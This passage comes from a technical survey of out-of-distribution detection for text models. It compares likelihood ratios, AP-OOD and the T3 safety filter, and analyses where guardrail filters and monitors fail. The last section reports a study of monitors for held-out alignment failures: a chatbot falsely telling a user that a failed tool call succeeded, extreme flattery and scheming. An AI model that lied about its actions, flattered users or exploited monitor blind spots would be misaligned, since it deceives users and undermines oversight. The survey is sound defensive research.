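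Whether SNLI should count as OOD is debatable. It has the same task and three labels as MultiNLI. Its sentences come from image captions, while MultiNLI covers many genres, including fiction and conversations. SNLI is therefore OOD by the broad definition and ID by the narrow one, and there is no reason to expect a classifier that handles it correctly to be less confident.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) treats a move from MultiNLI to SNLI as "background shift". It divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which don't. If the two are independent, the background features cancel out of the class probabilities, as d did in the two-property example.

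The table compares MSP from a RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model fine-tuned on the same ID texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each token on average, so it doesn't automatically rise with length. The table gives AUROC in percent, followed by the classifier's accuracy on ID and then OOD texts.

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
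| MultiNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 84.8 → 80.4 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 90.1 → 77.9 |
| RTE (same task, two labels) | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 75.1 → 82.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8 → 94.4 |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |

In the first four rows, the source changes but the task stays nearly the same. MSP is close to chance at detecting a new source when the classifier remains accurate on it, and does better when accuracy drops. Perplexity, which doesn't use labels, is better than MSP at detecting new sources, but MSP, which depends on labels, is better at detecting the new classes in the last two rows. The pattern is much the same on Domain Bench.

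So BART's high confidence on SNLI may be mostly justified. QNLI is more plausibly OOD, because it comes from a question-answering dataset and BART's three labels don't fit it. But Arora and colleagues left pairs of datasets with different tasks out of their tests, reasoning that users usually know what task a system is for. The MultiNLI experiment is good evidence that confidence doesn't reveal where a text came from, but much weaker evidence that it fails to flag inputs the classifier will get wrong.

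### Comparing two language models

Raw likelihood is misleading for text, as it is for images, partly because it falls as a text gets longer. A text's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.2, a 500-token text has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁵⁰. A 10-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 is less predictable per token, but its likelihood is far higher, at 10⁻¹⁰.

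Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, a paper first posted in 2024, correct for this by comparing two models. One is a general language model, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning on the ID texts. With the sign arranged so that higher means more normal, the score is

s(x) = log p(x | fine-tuned model) − log p(x | base model)

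Suppose a 300-token newsgroup post has an average log-probability per token of −3.0 under the base model and −2.7 after fine-tuning on newsgroups. Its log-likelihood ratio, the fine-tuned total minus the base total, is −810 + 900 = 90. A 20-token film review might average −3.5 per token before fine-tuning and −3.6 after, for a ratio of −72 + 70 = −2. Raw likelihood under the fine-tuned model ranks the review as more normal (−72 against −810), while the ratio correctly ranks the post as more normal.

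The base model has the same role as the background model in the likelihood ratios for images. Using it assumes that OOD inputs will be ordinary human language. Researchers had tried this approach before with GPT-2 and found that it worked less well than contrastive learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models.

With newsgroup posts as ID and short film reviews as OOD, the raw likelihood from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100%. That pair is easy, though, since a label-free distance on the features of a frozen RoBERTa had already reached 100%. Requests to digital assistants are a harder test because the OOD requests come from the same domain. The next table gives AUROC in percent for three such datasets. The last column is for a Mahalanobis detector trained on the labels.

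| ID data | Known classes | Raw likelihood | Ratio | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| ROSTD | 13 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

Labels make the largest difference on CLINC150, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its 150 classes. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that training an image network on more classes gave it more features for recognising a new one. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but they show that a score computed without labels can match one that uses them when there are few known classes.

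The ratio can do worse than raw likelihood when its assumption about OOD text is wrong. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, the ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 96.0% for raw likelihood. Spammers misspell words on purpose, and both models in the ratio presumably assign the misspellings low probability, so much of the evidence cancels out. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for raw likelihood.

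Short questions are also difficult, because the two models' likelihoods can differ little over a few tokens. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of 13.0% for separating maths problems from general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 75.1%. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, the same variant had an AUROC of 13.1% against the same yes-or-no questions, while scoring the answer alone gave 88.8%. Without OOD examples, choosing a variant would be hard.

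### Learning which tokens to look at

A change in the source of a text can matter even when the task stays the same. In 2023, Ren and colleagues observed that a model trained to summarise BBC articles sometimes responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". To detect such inputs, they averaged the feature vectors of a text's tokens and used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the result was from the averages for the training texts.

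Averaging can hide what is unusual. Suppose every ID text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the plain average with one that learns which tokens to emphasise:

1. Pass the ID texts through the frozen language model and keep the feature vector z of every token.
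2. For each of M learned directions w, compute a weighted average of a text's tokens, with weights proportional to exp(β w·z). The constant β controls how strongly the average favours tokens that point along w.
3. Project this average onto w, and subtract the same quantity computed over all the training tokens together.
4. Square the differences and add them up over the M directions. A large total means an unusual text.

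Training adjusts the directions to make the total small for ID texts, and an extra term keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. If β is 0 and there are as many directions as features, the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the example, take β = 1 and w = (1, 1). The ID tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the projected average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a value of 0, so their projected average is 0. The squared difference is 0 for ID texts and 3.7 for OOD texts.

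Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a summariser trained on BBC news, using four other text collections as OOD data. The average FPR95, here the share of OOD texts accepted, was 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best earlier method. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. These detectors use no class labels, but the summariser was trained on pairs of articles and summaries, which may have influenced what information its features contain.

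OOD inputs were much harder to detect in translation. AP-OOD, using the features of the model's output, had an average FPR95 of 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. This may be partly because three of the eight OOD sets come from the same WMT15 translation collection as the training data. AP-OOD accepted 94.2% of the sentences in one of these sets, which contains news. But it also accepted 88.2% of legal texts, which differ more clearly from the training data.

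### Known harm or typical use

Developers of chatbots often run a separate filter that blocks harmful prompts or responses. The filter is usually a classifier trained on text that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains three versions of a filter, each on a different labelled dataset, with annotations of the words that make a prompt unsafe.

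A safety filter trained on examples of harm resembles a label-dependent detector, because its features depend on those examples and may not capture a new kind of harm. It also resembles the classifier with an "other" class that Li and colleagues tested, which recognised new outliers mainly when they resembled those in training.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, model acceptable prompts instead and flag whatever looks atypical. Their filter, T3, applies Forte's four statistics to text:

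1. Compute the features of a large set of acceptable prompts with three frozen text encoders, and scale every feature vector to length 1.
2. For each new prompt and each encoder, compute precision, density, recall and coverage, which gives 12 numbers.
3. Fit a model to the values of these numbers for acceptable prompts. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians, and another uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal values.
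4. Flag a prompt whose combination of values is unusual.

No step uses a harmful example, but someone must still decide which prompts are acceptable, and that choice provides some of the information that labels would. The main text describes a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts from three instruction datasets. The appendix adds a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, whose supposedly safe responses contain lists of profanities, according to the paper.

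The next table compares the second version of T3 with PolyGuard (a filter trained on labelled data) and Perspective API (a commercial toxicity scorer). Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in percent. FPR95 is the share of acceptable prompts wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful text | T3 | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 99.4 / 2.0 | 78.3 / 53.2 | 92.1 / 51.7 |
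| CivilComments (online comments) | 96.8 / 17.2 | 79.0 / 54.5 | 97.1 / 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8 / 17.3 | 86.7 / 66.5 | 79.0 / 95.6 |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 75.9 / 68.0 | 85.0 / 78.0 | 68.3 / 100 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 60.8 / 87.6 | 80.7 / 72.7 | 79.2 / 84.3 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless lookalikes) | 58.0 / 87.6 | 80.1 / 87.1 | 79.3 / 73.8 |

T3 does extremely well on offensive posts but poorly on several sets of harmful requests. Ganguly and colleagues report 37-fold fewer false alarms on OffensEval than the best baseline, but that figure compares T3 with the filter DuoGuard, which had an FPR95 of 75.2%. Perspective API was a stronger baseline on OffensEval, and the reduction against it is about 26-fold. On CivilComments, Perspective API is slightly better than T3.

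The comparison also puts some labelled filters at a disadvantage. If a filter outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and misses more than 5% of the harmful texts, it can reach the required 95% detection rate only by flagging everything, so its FPR95 is 100%. On OffensEval, for example, Llama Guard's FPR95 is 100% when calculated from its ordinary outputs and 70.0% when calculated from its probabilities.

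### Is harmful text atypical?

T3 depends on the premise that harmful prompts lie outside the range of normal use. It could therefore miss a request for a polite email that tricks a customer into revealing a bank password, because that request looks much like any other request for an email. It could also flag a harmless question in Swahili about a rare beetle, because the question may be unlike anything in the reference set.

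T3's strongest results don't test this premise well. The harmful texts come from each benchmark, while the acceptable ones come from the instruction datasets. A social media post differs from an instruction in style as well as content, so a detector could separate the two without responding to offensiveness. ImageNet-OOD was built to avoid this problem with images. A fairer test would add harmless posts from the same websites and check whether the detector accepts them.

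Simpler label-free detectors provide more direct evidence against the premise. With features from one encoder, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 27.2% on AdvBench, 25.2% on BeaverTails and 22.4% on MaliciousInstruct. These scores are far below chance, so harmful requests tended to look more typical than acceptable prompts by this measure, possibly because they are short, plain instructions, which would put them near the centre of a collection of instructions.

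T3 does much better on AdvBench, but part of its advantage may come from processing many similar prompts at once. Two of its statistics, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts in the test batch, as in Forte. Removing them raised FPR95 from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval, and from 1.1% to 34.9% on XSafety, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. These statistics may help less in a chatbot that receives one harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones than they do in the benchmark.

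T3's performance also depends on the choice of encoders. Its FPR95 on OffensEval was 2.0% with the original three encoders but about 40% in tests with larger ones. Ganguly and colleagues interpret these tests as showing that T3's advantage comes from its method, since the other detectors did even worse. The method may explain why T3 outperformed the other detectors, but such a large change makes it hard to predict how well T3 would work with another encoder.

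Ganguly and colleagues found that every method they tried performed close to chance when the preferred responses in hh-rlhf were treated as acceptable and the rejected ones as harmful. The two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, and their features are nearly identical. They conclude that typicality works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions, and they recommend adding a model that reasons about intent for the cases in between.

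### Needless refusals, other languages and speed

OR-Bench tests whether a filter blocks harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. T3 with the Gaussian mixture had an FPR95 of 22.2%, better than DuoGuard's 43.5% but worse than Llama Guard's 14.8%. However, T3's reference set was 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept this kind of prompt from examples, but it doesn't show how often T3 would block such prompts with a general reference set.

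Across 14 languages in RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, the AUROC of the one-class version stayed between 97.7% and 98.2%. DuoGuard did better in French (99.3%) and much worse in Russian (82.5%). Ganguly and colleagues say that T3 learned only from English and infer that harmful content has a similar signature in every language. But if the acceptable test prompts were also in English, T3 could separate toxic French prompts from them partly by language. Ruling this out would require including harmless French prompts in the test.

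T3's speed is less open to dispute. The researchers built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and checked each response every 20 words as the model generated it. With these checks, generating responses to 5,000 prompts took 40.3 seconds instead of 38.0, or 6% longer. They used a very small language model, with 125 million parameters, because it generates text quickly and so would test the filter under heavy load. On finished responses, T3 took about 150 milliseconds per batch of 64, compared with 108 for DuoGuard and 374 for PolyGuard.

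### Using both kinds of filter

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, test whether OOD detectors can help a filter trained on labelled examples catch kinds of failure that were not in its training data. Commercial filters have been trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own filters on a restricted set of conversations and held out seven kinds of failure, including deception about using software tools, extreme flattery and scheming.

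In one example, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeds and is labelled "safe". In the test conversation, the call fails, but the chatbot tells the user that it succeeded. A filter trained on these labels accepts the conversation because it has learned that tool calls are safe, while an OOD detector flags it because failed calls never occurred in training.

Across the seven kinds of failure, the labelled filter alone caught 39% on average at a low false alarm rate. Adding a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a labelled filter with 20 times as many parameters. The labelled filter and the two added measures evidently miss somewhat different failures.

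These experiments did not include T3, and they measured the false alarm rate on ordinary safe conversations, which an OOD detector is least likely to flag. To check whether harmless but unusual text would be flagged, Feng and colleagues also included 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest that developers add such conversations to the training data after a detector flags them, which requires a person to decide first that they are harmless.
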